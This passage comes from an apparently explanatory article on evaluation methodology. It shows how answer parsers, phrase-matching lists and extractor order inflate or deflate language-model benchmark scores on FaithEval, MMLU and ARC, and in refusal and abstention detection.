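| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.7 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 51.1 |

Larger models usually fail less often, but on GPQA, OLMo-3 32B fails more than twice as often as the 7B version, and the smallest Qwen-3 model never fails. Failure rates also vary widely by benchmark. Only two of the 36 models fail on more than 10% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 19 on GPQA. Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so the 2,048-token limit may have cut off some responses before the final line. A parser that works well on easy questions may therefore fail often on hard ones, even with the same model and prompt.

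To measure how much these failures lowered scores, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, label each response as correct or incorrect. Human evaluators agreed with its labels on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212. By these labels, parsing failures lowered OLMo-3 32B's GPQA score by 22.3 points, which implies that about 44% of its unreadable responses were correct. The parser failed on a quarter of Llama-3 8B's responses, but the model's score fell by only 2.0 points, which implies that only about 8% of the unreadable responses were correct. Dropping unreadable responses would therefore remove almost only wrong answers from Llama-3 8B's results, but it would also remove many correct answers from OLMo-3 32B's.

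A low failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate score, because the program still has to compare the extracted text with the key. It required an exact match for multiple-choice questions, so it would reject "B) 5 m/s" when the key is "B". Qwen-3 32B scored 38.6 points too low on GPQA, and 37.3 of those points were lost in the comparison. SmolLM-2 1.7B had a failure rate of 0.0% on ARC-Challenge but lost 57.2 points.

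These errors also changed the ranking. On average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points and fell about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 4B's score was only 0.3 points too high, but it rose about six places because models above it lost points.

The parser also gave some models too much credit. On GPQA, Apertus 8B scored 5.8 points higher than Nemotron's labels implied. Llama-3 1B scored 2.0 points higher, even though more than a third of its responses were unreadable. Those responses lowered its score by 3.8 points, but it gained 5.8 because the parser counted answers as correct that Nemotron had labelled incorrect. Some of that difference may come from errors in the labels rather than the parser.

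Four of the study's benchmarks are closer to faithfulness tests because they ask the model to answer from a supplied passage. Most of the larger models almost always wrote the requested marker, but their scores were still far too low. The grading measured how closely an answer's words matched the key, and longer answers often failed even when they were right. On SQuAD-v2, a set of questions about short passages, Phi-4 14B had no parsing failures but scored 45.5 points too low and dropped 18 places.

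### A gain that came mostly from format

Training can change where a model writes its answer, so comparisons of a model before and after training are especially prone to unequal parser errors. Lyu's main experiment measured this effect in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Developers often test such models on general benchmarks like MMLU and take a higher score as evidence that the training helped beyond mathematics.

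Lyu studied seven pairs of released models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained from it directly by reinforcement learning. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks under two prompts. One prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and the other added no format instructions.

Lyu then scored the same outputs with five extractors for multiple-choice questions. Four came from public evaluation or training code. Lyu wrote the fifth, called the fixed extractor, which reads only explicitly stated letters. Because the outputs are the same, any difference between two extractors' scores comes from the extractors.

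In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version boxed the letter B. Both were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes credited just the trained version. Measured with the five extractors over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, this pair showed the following gains from training.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
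|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box, otherwise the whole response | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | First "Answer: X" | −1.8 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or an explicit statement in the text | +9.8 |

Lyu calls the difference between the gain from a public extractor and the gain from the fixed extractor the format gain. Divided by the gain from the public extractor, it gives the format share:

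format share = (reported gain − gain by the fixed extractor) / reported gain.

For the two extractors that gave 30.6 points, the format gain is 20.8 points and the format share is 68%. To combine many comparisons, Lyu adds up the gains before dividing, so a comparison with almost no gain can't dominate the result.

The main result covers MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu included a comparison only if the 95% interval for the gain under the public extractor had a lower end of at least 2 points. The fixed extractor also had to find answers in at least half of each model's responses, and the two models' rates could differ by no more than 20 points. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor on the same outputs, so the format share was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

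Most of the difference came from where the models put their answers. Among general multiple-choice responses that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. The difference was wider (34.7% against 81.9%) on questions where neither model reached the length limit, so length limits don't explain it. On free-form mathematics benchmarks, both models boxed almost every answer, and the box-only extractors showed a format gain close to zero. On the general benchmarks, training raised *s* for the box-only extractors much more than it raised *a*.

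The format share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box, and 86% when it did not. It fell to 75% when Lyu included every comparison that had a non-zero reported gain and met the requirement on finding answers. It was 77% when Lyu replaced the fixed extractor with the language models that had checked its readings. The answers that only the language models found were more often correct for the trained models. The language models read only a sample of the responses, too small to show whether the difference between 77% and 82% is real.

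The fixed extractor also makes mistakes. On the ARC-Challenge outputs in the table, it found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses and 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting these 43 responses as correct would raise the base model's accuracy by 8.6 points, so the true gain was probably much smaller than 9.8. In a sample of 80 of these questions, the language-model readers found both models correct 90% of the time.

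The highest and lowest gains measured with the public extractors differed by a median of 15 points across all combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt. Part of this spread comes from extractors that look for an "Answer:" line, which neither prompt requested. Without those extractors, the median falls to about 10 points, which is still larger than many differences evaluators report between models.

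### How far the result applies

The result did not hold for the one larger pair with enough clear gains to analyse. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, the format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had decided before generating the outputs that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. When asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its responses, so training could barely raise that rate. Without that request, even the trained model used a box in only 14.8% of its responses. The pair differs from the others in size, training method and developer, so it can't show which of these explains the difference.

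The four pairs behind the 82% also come from closely related releases. They use only three base models, and the pairs built on Qwen models account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. The result could differ for other model families.

Lyu's results also depend on the choice of prompts and extractors. Almost all of the reported gain comes from extractors that check for a box first, which their original code doesn't use on most of these benchmarks. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, gave a format share of 56% on its own comparisons, compared with 85% and 83% for the two box-only extractors. The prompt can change the share just as much. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pilot described above, placing the request for a box differently gave a share of 31%, while the main experiment's two prompts gave 88% and 86% for the same pair on MMLU.

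The 82% also does not describe the gains that developers published. SimpleRL-Zoo, whose models make up three of the four pairs, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU after training, a gain of 18.6 points. That evaluation used its own prompt, random sampling and a script that can read letters in the text. Lyu's outputs for the same pair came from a prompt asking for a boxed answer. On those outputs, a box-only extractor gave a gain of 31.8 points, the fixed extractor a gain of 3.8, and the Qwen2.5-Math extractor a loss of 12.2. Lyu did not reproduce the original evaluation, so it is unknown how much of the published gain came from formatting. Similar errors are possible elsewhere, since 13 of the 17 comparable results that Lyu found in a survey of 18 releases came from reading answers out of generated text.

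Lyu's benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the 82% is not an estimate for faithfulness tests. The same problem could still arise on FaithEval's counterfactual task if training a model to follow supplied passages also changed how it wrote its answers. A model that learned to reply with only a letter might gain points without becoming more faithful. If it learned to discuss the passage before choosing, a first-letter parser might lower its score even though it followed the passage more often.

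## Detecting abstention by matching phrases

FaithEval's unanswerable task has no lettered options, so the parser has to identify abstentions by their wording. A common method is phrase matching, which counts a response as an abstention if it contains any phrase on a fixed list. Safety researchers use the same technique to count refusals of harmful requests.

Ming and colleagues report results under two lists of phrases that count as abstention. Strict matching accepts only "unknown", the word the prompt asks for. The word can appear anywhere in the response, so "The answer is unknown" passes just as "Unknown" does. Non-strict matching also accepts "no answer", "no information", "not" and "unclear".

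The researchers chose the extra phrases after studying how open and proprietary models worded their outputs. The list therefore suits those models, but other models may word their abstentions differently.

The broadest entry is "not". It matches "does not say", "is not mentioned" and "could not be determined", so these don't need their own entries. But it also matches any answer that denies something, such as "Carpooling, not transit".

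### How the text becomes a match

Anyone writing a phrase matcher also has to decide whether to match whole words or any run of characters, whether to ignore capitalization, and whether to search the whole response or only the final answer. Ming and colleagues published example code in the README of the benchmark's code repository. The code puts the response in lower case, replaces punctuation with spaces, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. It then checks whether any listed phrase occurs anywhere in the cleaned text, even inside a longer word.

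This may not be the code that produced the published results, since according to the README, a full evaluation script will come later. The example prompt also differs from the one in the paper. It tells the model to give only the exact answer and not to be verbose, which should produce shorter responses and fewer accidental matches.

Matching any run of characters (a substring) catches some abstentions that whole-word matching would miss, but it also produces false matches. The letters "not" occur in "cannot" and "nothing", so the code correctly counts "The passage says nothing about 2009" as an abstention. They also occur in "another", "noted" and "Notre Dame". If a model invents the answer "Notre Dame" for a question that its passage can't answer, the code scores the answer as a correct abstention.

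Lower-casing the response before matching is hard to avoid, because a model that declines in one word will usually write "Unknown" with a capital. But then a response that names the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier also matches "unknown".

Removing punctuation also splits contractions, so "It isn't stated" becomes "it isn t stated", which doesn't contain "not" or any other listed phrase. Adding "isn't stated" to the list wouldn't help, because the code cleans the response but not the list. The entry would have to be "isn t stated". Cleaning also removes the word "the", so an entry that includes it can never match.

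Deleting articles can create a phrase the model didn't write. "No, the answer is carpooling" becomes "no answer is carpooling", which contains "no answer".

The table shows the results of applying three matchers to ten possible responses to the Dallas question, whose passage gives no 2009 figures for carpooling or transit. The first two follow the README code, one with the strict list and the other with the non-strict list. The third cleans the text in the same way and uses the non-strict list, but matches only whole words.

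| Response | What it does | Strict list | Non-strict list, substrings | Non-strict list, whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | abstains | match | match | match |
| The passage does not say | abstains | none | match | match |
| The passage cannot settle this | abstains | none | match | none |
| It isn't stated | abstains | none | none | none |
| Insufficient evidence | abstains | none | none | none |
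| Another source says transit | answers | none | match | none |
| Carpooling, not transit | answers | none | match | match |
| No, the answer is carpooling | answers | none | match | match |
| Carpooling, though the passage does not give 2009 figures | answers | none | match | match |
| The author is unknown, but the answer is carpooling | answers | match | match | match |

The strict list finds one of the five abstentions and wrongly reports one of the five answers as an abstention. The non-strict list finds three abstentions when it matches substrings, but it also reports all five answers as abstentions. Requiring whole words removes the false match on "Another" but also loses the correct one on "cannot". These responses are deliberately difficult, so the counts don't show how often each matcher fails in practice.

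Searching only the final answer would prevent some of the false matches. If the matcher read only the text after "the answer is", it would find "carpooling" in the eighth and tenth responses and report no abstention. The other responses don't contain that phrase, so the evaluator would need to request it in the prompt. A stricter rule, requiring the whole cleaned response to be "unknown", makes no false matches in the table, but it doesn't count "The answer is unknown" as an abstention.

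A more specific pattern can also do better than a bare "not". For example, a matcher could leave apostrophes in place and accept "unknown", or a "not" or "n't" directly followed by a verb such as "say", "stated", "give" or "mention". It would find three of the five abstentions, including "It isn't stated", and mislabel only two of the five answers as abstentions. But this pattern was made to fit these ten responses and, like all the matchers in the table, would miss "No figures for 2009 appear in the text".

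### Why a loose list helps on some benchmarks and hurts on others

Abstention is the correct response to every item in FaithEval's unanswerable task, so adding phrases to the list can raise a model's score but never lower it. A parser that reported an abstention for every response would give every model 100%. On a benchmark that also contains answerable questions, false matches can lower a model's score.

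*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in counting a response as an abstention if it contains any phrase on a predefined list. Its benchmark treats a question as unanswerable only if the model shows no sign of knowing the answer and the supplied context is irrelevant, which is true of a quarter of the cases. This differs from contextual faithfulness, because a model that knows the answer is expected to give it even when the context is irrelevant.

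The measure of abstention is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of detected abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the parser detects an abstention. A model that never abstains scores zero, while one that always abstains has perfect recall but low precision.

An invented example shows how a loose phrase list affects the two kinds of benchmark. Suppose a model abstains on 150 of 250 unanswerable questions and 50 of 750 answerable ones. Its true abstention rate on the unanswerable questions is 60%, and its true F1 is 66.7%. The table gives the measured values for two parsers that both detect 90% of real abstentions. The tighter parser misclassifies 5% of the other responses as abstentions, and the looser one misclassifies 20%.

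| | Measured abstention rate, unanswerable questions only | Measured F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Tighter list | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| Looser list | 62.0% | 52.5% |

The looser list raises the first score by six points and lowers the second by about seven. On the unanswerable questions alone, its score is closer to the true one because its false matches happen to offset the abstentions it misses. An evaluator who chose a list by its effect on FaithEval's unanswerable task would therefore tend to prefer a loose one, whether or not the extra matches were real abstentions.

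The prompt also affects what a phrase list can find. Kim and colleagues tested four models on Natural Questions, one of their three datasets, and found abstention F1 scores between 0.09 and 2.18 out of 100 when the prompt did not mention abstaining. With an explicit instruction to abstain where necessary, the scores rose to between 45 and 53. Most of this rise probably reflects more abstention, since models often answer unless told they may decline. But an instruction can also change the words a model uses to decline, and a phrase list can't separate an increase in abstention from a change to wording that the list recognises.

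### Strict and non-strict results on FaithEval

Ming and colleagues scored 18 models on the unanswerable task under both lists. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now more useful as evidence about scoring than as a guide to current systems. The table gives the results for 11 of the models, with each model's rank among all 18.

| Model | Strict (%) | Non-strict (%) | Difference in points | Strict rank | Non-strict rank |
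|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 63.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 59.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.6 | 48.2 | 0.6 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 48.6 | 1.8 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6 | 38.8 | 1.2 | 11 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.1 | 30.8 | 0.7 | 12 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.0 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 15 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13.1 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 16 | 16 |
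| Phi-3-medium | 7.4 | 25.3 | 17.9 | 17 | 15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.3 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 18 | 18 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that performance is stable for most models, and for 14 of the 18, scores differ by 2.0 points or less between the strict and non-strict phrase lists. The exceptions are Mistral-7B and the three Phi models. Mistral-7B trails Llama-3-8B by 1.1 points under the strict list but leads it by 8.7 under the non-strict one. Phi-3-medium goes from 6.0 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9.9 points ahead. The top six models rank the same under both lists.

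The choice of list also affects one of the paper's main findings. Ming and colleagues report that models score between 13.6 and 68.4 points lower on unanswerable contexts than on the original ones. Phi-3-medium has the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4% under strict matching. Its score still drops by 50.5 points under non-strict matching, so more than a quarter of the reported drop depends on whether the four extra phrases count.

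For Phi-3-medium, the non-strict list adds about 450 matches among roughly 2,500 responses. These could be abstentions in the model's own words, such as "The passage does not mention this", or answers that happen to contain "not". The published table doesn't show which phrase matched, and no human labelled the responses, so we can't tell which they are. If none of the added matches were abstentions, about 19% of the responses without "unknown" would be answers that happen to contain one of the other phrases. That seems high if the model mostly answered in a few words, as the prompt asked, but quite possible if it wrote several sentences.

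The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo depends on how many of Phi-3-medium's added matches are real abstentions. If the strict matches are all correct and neither list misses an abstention, about a third of the added matches would have to be real for Phi-3-medium to equal GPT-3.5 Turbo's strict score, and a little under half to equal GPT-3.5 Turbo's non-strict score. A person spending thirty seconds on each of the 450 responses could check them all in less than four hours.

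The effect also varies with the questions. Phi-3-medium's score rises by 32 points on items made from SQuAD and by 30 points on items from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. It rises by only 2.8 points on items from SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results. The model may decline less often on SearchQA, or its responses there may be shorter. An evaluator who compared the two lists on SearchQA alone would conclude that the choice of list hardly affects the score.

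For GPT-4o, by contrast, the non-strict list adds only five matches, although about 1,000 of its responses don't contain "unknown". Those responses were probably short answers, since the letters "not" almost never appear in them, even within longer words. GPT-4o seems to have either used the requested word or answered the question, so its abstentions are easy to count.

A small difference between the lists doesn't prove that either score is right. Both lists miss "It isn't stated" and "Insufficient evidence", and both count "The author is unknown, but the answer is carpooling" as an abstention. The true abstention rate may therefore fall outside the range between the strict and non-strict scores.

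Longer responses make accidental matches more likely. If each sentence of an answer has a 5% chance of containing a listed phrase, a one-sentence answer has a 5% chance of matching and a six-sentence answer about 26%. With the step-by-step prompt that Ming and colleagues tried, the best model reached 71.8% on the unanswerable task, compared with 62.1% for the best model under the default prompt and strict matching. A model might answer "Carpooling" and then explain, "The passage does not give figures for 2009, so I used those for 2015." Under the non-strict list, this would count as an abstention, even though the model made the error the item tests for.

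### The word "conflict"

The inconsistent task, where the documents support different answers, has its own phrase lists. The strict list contains only "conflict". The non-strict list adds "conflicting", "disagreement", "inconsistent", "inconsistency", "contradictory", "contradiction", "two answers", "2 answers" and "multiple answers". The strict and non-strict scores that Ming and colleagues report for this task are identical to three decimal places for 17 of the 18 models. Only Mixtral-8x7B's score changes, from 41.6% to 41.7%. With 150 items from each of ten datasets, the difference is a single response out of about 27,000 across all the models.

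Substring matching explains part of this. "Conflicting" contains "conflict", so a substring matcher already counts it under the strict list. The prompt probably explains more, since it contains both the phrase "conflicting information" and the requested answer "conflict", and a model that detects the problem is likely to repeat one of them. The set of models also differs slightly between the two tasks. Mistral-7B, which gained 10.5 points from the longer list on the unanswerable task, doesn't appear in the results for the inconsistent task. Phi-3-medium does, and its score stays at 4.0% with the longer list.

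The identical columns are weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because the longer list omits some of the most natural ways to report a conflict. It has the nouns "disagreement" and "contradiction" but not the verbs, so it misses "The documents disagree" and "The sources contradict each other". It also misses "There are inconsistencies between the documents", because "inconsistencies" contains neither of the listed words "inconsistent" and "inconsistency". For the question about the tiger in *Life of Pi*, a model might write, "One document calls it Richard Parker and the other calls it William Shakespeare." This reports the conflict more fully than the single word would, but it matches no phrase on either list.

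False matches are also possible, even with the strict list. If a question is about a war and the model answers "The conflict ended in 1953", scoring with either list counts the answer as reporting a disagreement between the documents. One of the ten source datasets consists of news stories, so questions about armed conflicts may well occur, but the published results don't show how many there are. Matching whole words wouldn't help, because "conflict" has two meanings. A matcher would have to check what the conflict is between, for example by requiring "documents", "sources" or "information" nearby.

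### Comparisons with human labels

FaithEval's published results don't compare either list with human readings of the responses. Two studies from 2026 compared phrase matching with human readings, but they looked at refusals of harmful or seemingly harmful requests rather than abstentions. Their error rates show how often phrase matching can misjudge whether a model declined, but those rates may not carry over to questions about a passage.

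Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the less favourable result in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, which tested how 32 models respond to requests for toxin designs. To evaluate methods of detecting refusals, they sampled 200 responses across the models. Two people labelled each response independently, agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion. The phrase matcher used 31 substrings, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The HarmBench list is named "refusal prefixes", but the matcher counted a phrase anywhere in the response.

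| | Matcher reports a refusal | Matcher reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response refuses | 53 | 41 | 94 |
| Response complies | 4 | 102 | 106 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

Quan and colleagues report that 93.0% of the responses the phrase matcher flagged as refusals were refusals, but that it detected only 56.4% of all refusals. It therefore flagged 28.5% of the responses, although people judged 47% to be refusals. Most of the refusals it missed used indirect language that no phrase on the list covered. Two language-model graders did better on the same sample, agreeing with the human labels on 94.0% and 90.0% of responses, compared with 77.5% for the phrase matcher.

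An evaluator who reads only the responses the matcher flags can miss errors of this kind. In this sample, 53 of the 57 flagged responses were real refusals, so the flags would look reliable. The 41 refusals the matcher missed were among the 143 responses it did not flag.

If a list made errors at these rates on abstentions, the measured abstention rate would be 11.7% for a model that abstains on 15% of questions and 50.1% for one that abstains on 88%. The 73-point difference would shrink to about 38 points. The measured rate would fall less for a model that declines in set phrases than for one that explains why it is declining.

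Phrase matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to annihilate bed bugs. Three of them labelled every response. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label as they did 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, did so 96.3% of the time.

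These figures leave out the 49 responses on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably also the hardest for a program. Joad and colleagues also compared each method with each annotator over the full set. Phrase matching agreed with the three annotators on 87.6%, 84.1% and 86.9% of responses, and the WildGuard classifier on 88.0%, 94.9% and 90.0%. The annotators agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3%. A study with only one annotator could therefore have found phrase matching almost as good as WildGuard, using the first annotator's labels, or nearly 11 points worse, using the second's.

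Some of the disputed responses resemble the answers with caveats in the FaithEval examples. One begins with a statement that the model can't give specific pest control advice because it is an AI, then gives general information about bed bugs. Matching on "I can't" or "As an AI" would label this a refusal, but a reader might reasonably label it partial help. On the Dallas question, readers could also disagree about "The passage does not give 2009 figures, but carpooling was ahead in 2015", which identifies the missing information and adds a related fact without presenting it as the answer. Human labels for such responses depend on the instructions readers receive, and a longer phrase list can't resolve the ambiguity.

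Several differences could explain why phrase matching agreed with people 77.5% of the time in one study and 90.0% in the other. Quan and colleagues drew on 32 models with different refusal styles and kept disputed responses. Joad and colleagues used different prompts and excluded disputed responses from the 90.0% figure. They also report only overall agreement, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors were missed refusals or false ones. This matters because missed refusals lower the measured refusal rate and false ones raise it.

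Phrase matching should agree most closely with human judgment when a model declines in a few predictable words and otherwise answers briefly. GPT-4o's responses on FaithEval's unanswerable task seem to fit that description. The method is likely to do worse when a model explains why it can't answer, hedges an answer or declines in words that aren't on the phrase list.

It is unclear whether abstentions are easier to detect than refusals of harmful requests. FaithEval's prompt gives the model a specific word to use when abstaining, which should help a matcher find abstentions by models that follow the instruction. When models don't follow it, their abstentions may be harder to detect than refusals, because abstentions often mention the missing fact and have no stock opening such as "I'm sorry". The word "not" is also a weaker signal of abstention than of refusal, since answers drawn from a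 passage use it for many other purposes.

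## Telling abstentions from wrong and unreadable answers

A phrase list can identify responses that decline to answer, but not the reason they decline. A model may decline because the passage lacks the answer, because its safety policy rules out the subject, or because none of the listed options is right. A response may also contain no answer because it ended early. A parser that puts all of these in one category can give a model credit for noticing missing evidence when it didn't.

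### Five cases that parsers confuse

The table gives a test response and a suggested grade for each case. Two of the responses are to the question about Dallas commuters, and the refusal is to a question about a medical passage.

| Case | Test response | Grade if the passage lacks the answer | Grade if the passage gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains for lack of evidence | The passage has no 2009 figures for either group | correct abstention | false abstention |
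| Refuses on policy | I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice | policy refusal, no credit | policy refusal, no credit |
| Chooses "I don't know" | E (listed as "I don't know") | correct abstention | false abstention |
| Chooses "none of the above" | D (listed as "None of the above") | wrong, if the list also has "I don't know" | correct only if every other option is wrong |
| Gives no readable answer | In 2009, the share of Dallas commuters who | unreadable, no credit | unreadable, no credit |

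A model gets the same grade for abstaining in a sentence as for choosing the "I don't know" option, because in both cases it declines for lack of an answer. Many benchmarks shuffle their options, so "I don't know" may be E on one item and B on the next. When a model replies with only a letter, the parser therefore needs a record of what that letter stood for on that item.

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) separates policy refusals, which are caused by a harmful request, from abstentions, which are caused by insufficient evidence. A model that won't give medical advice would probably have refused even with the complete passage, so its refusal isn't evidence that it noticed a missing fact. An evaluator who only wants to count invented answers might still accept the refusal, since it makes no false claim. If the parser records policy refusals separately, readers can choose whether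 to accept them.

Choosing "none of the above" is a claim that the other options are wrong. On the Dallas question, with carpooling and transit as the other options, it would mean that neither was more common in 2009, and the passage supports that no better than it supports "carpooling". On FaithEval's tree-branch question, if the list left out "Wood is magnetic", the answer the passage supports, a model that followed the passage would have to reject every remaining option. Counting that choice as an abstention would hide the fact that the model had found the answer. When a benchmark offers "none of the above" as the only way to decline, as some do, a parser can't tell whether the model is abstaining or rejecting the other options.

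Evaluators disagree about how to score unreadable responses. Hasanov and colleagues count them as failures to abstain on their multiple-choice tests. On a second benchmark, graded by an LLM judge, they drop any response the judge can't classify. Suppose a model gives 30 abstentions, 6 answers and 4 unreadable responses to 40 unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate is 75% if the unreadable responses count as failures and 83% if the evaluator drops them. Replacing unreadable responses with random options is worse when one option is "I don't know", because some of them would then count as correct abstentions.

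### When a response contains both a letter and a phrase

A multiple-choice test that allows abstention needs both an extractor to read option letters and a phrase matcher to detect abstentions. Many scripts run one first and use the other only if the first finds nothing, so the grade of a response that matches both depends on which runs first.

The next table is for a hypothetical test with ten options per question, A to J, the most that MMLU-Pro questions have. The extractor takes the first standalone option letter. The phrase matcher uses FaithEval's non-strict list, which includes "not", and counts a match even when "not" is part of a longer word.

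| Response | Actual meaning | Letters first | Phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot tell from the passage | abstention | I | abstention |
| B, though the passage does not say why | B | B | abstention |
| I'd choose C | C | I | I |
| A definite answer isn't possible | abstention | A | A |

If a script looks for an option letter before it checks for abstention phrases, it will score "I cannot tell from the passage" as option I. The model then loses credit for a correct abstention on an unanswerable question, or gains a point it didn't earn on an answerable question whose correct option is I. In a four-option test, I isn't a valid letter, so the script goes on to the phrase matcher. A script that worked well on MMLU could therefore misgrade abstentions on MMLU-Pro.

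Checking for abstention phrases first fixes the scoring of that response but misclassifies "B, though the passage does not say why". The model chose B and added a caveat, but the scorer counts the answer as an abstention because it contains "not". The model then loses a point if B is correct, or gains one for answering an unanswerable question.

Both orders can cause scoring errors, and each favours a different style of response. Reading letters first hurts models that begin their abstentions with "I", while checking phrases first changes the grades of models that hedge their answers. Switching the order of the two checks could therefore make two models swap places in a ranking.

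A better script runs both the extractor and the matcher on every response. If only one of them finds something, the script records that result. If neither does, it marks the response as unreadable. If the extractor finds an ordinary option and the matcher finds an abstention, the script flags a conflict. A response such as "E) I don't know" is not a conflict when E is the abstention option, since the letter and the phrase agree.

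Suppose 1,000 responses to unanswerable questions include 600 with only an abstention phrase, 290 with only a letter, 80 with both and 30 with neither. The abstention rate is 60% if a script checks for letters first and 68% if it checks for phrases first. A script with a fixed order would report only one of these rates, with no sign that the other was possible. A person could settle the 80 conflicts in 40 minutes by spending thirty seconds on each.

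The script doesn't flag every error. In the table, "I'd choose C" and "A definite answer isn't possible" each contain a misleading letter and no listed phrase, so the script finds no conflict and records the wrong option. The true abstention rate can therefore lie outside the 60% to 68% range.

### Abstention as a listed option

An evaluator can avoid much of this by listing abstention among the options, so that the model can abstain by choosing a letter. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, using questions about recent news from the RealTime QA dataset. Each question came with documents from a web search, which sometimes lacked the answer. The researchers added "I don't know" to the choices and made it the correct one when the documents lacked the answer, which gave 63 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions.

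One question asked which African country the runner Mo Farah had been trafficked to Britain from, but the retrieved text was a short biography of a gas campaigner. GPT-3.5 chose "Somalia" under the basic prompt, but "I don't know" when the prompt presented the text as the words of a man named Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities of the choices instead of parsing written responses. This avoids misreading a response but requires deciding how to score each choice. Multiplying a choice's token probabilities tends to penalise longer choices, and "I don't know" usually has more tokens than a country's name. Adjusting for length reduces the penalty. Zhou and colleagues tried three calculations and kept the one that worked best for each model, which was the plain product for GPT-3.5 and the length-adjusted version for Llama 2.

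A more recent benchmark, ArcticAbstain, lists "I abstain from answering" as one of five options. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues built it from 194 questions about findings in Arctic research (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026). Each question has one version that lists the correct answer with three wrong ones, and another that replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Models receive no passage, so the benchmark doesn't test contextual faithfulness.

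The question is answerable in both versions, and only the options change. Abstaining when the correct answer is missing therefore roughly means "none of the above". A model that abstains when the correct answer is listed probably can't identify it, or has too little confidence in any option to choose one. The benchmark records the same choice in both cases, so the reason can't be determined from the letter alone.

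If abstention is a listed option and the model replies with only a letter, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether "It isn't stated" is on a phrase list or whether a caveat cancels an answer. But models don't always reply with only a letter, so parsers for these tests often keep some phrase matching.

*Dr. No*, by Hasanov and colleagues, studies how to make vision-language models, which answer questions about images, abstain more reliably by adjusting their internal activations. In one of its tests, UNK-VQA, each question has three ordinary options and one marked "Unanswerable", in shuffled order. The parser looks for an option's letter or text. It counts a response as an abstention if the response selects the "Unanswerable" option or matches "Unanswerable", "None of the above", "No answer" or "I cannot answer".

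Four specific strings should produce far fewer false matches than a bare "not", though they also miss abstentions such as "The picture doesn't show this". Including "None of the above" makes sense for MM-UPD, another of the study's tests, because some of its items offer those words as the abstention option. The published description doesn't specify which match takes precedence or whether a string must make up the whole response, so "B. No answer fits perfectly, but this is closest" might count as B or as an abstention.

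A phrase list is especially useful in one of the study's conditions, where a general instruction requires the model to respond with exactly "unanswerable" when it can't answer from the image, but the question requires it to reply with only a letter. The model can't follow both instructions, so the parser has to accept either form.

Listing an abstention option also makes abstaining easier. It tells the model that it may decline, and the model can recognise a suitable option instead of working out that something is missing. The model can also abstain by luck, which almost never happens when it guesses in free text. A model that picked letters at random on UNK-VQA would be right on 25% of the unanswerable questions, and LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, the main model in the study, was right on 33.2%.

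The wording of the option may also matter. When Hasanov and colleagues replaced "Unanswerable" with "The image does not provide enough information", LLaVA's reported accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 46.1%. With "No listed answer is supported by the image", it was 32.7%. The rise to 46.1% is doubtful, however. The reported accuracy on answerable questions was 32.9%, which would make the harmonic mean of the two accuracies 38.4%, but the study gives 34.8%. At least one of these numbers is probably a misprint. If it is the 46.1%, the other two imply an accuracy of about 37% on unanswerable questions, and the effect of the wording is much smaller.

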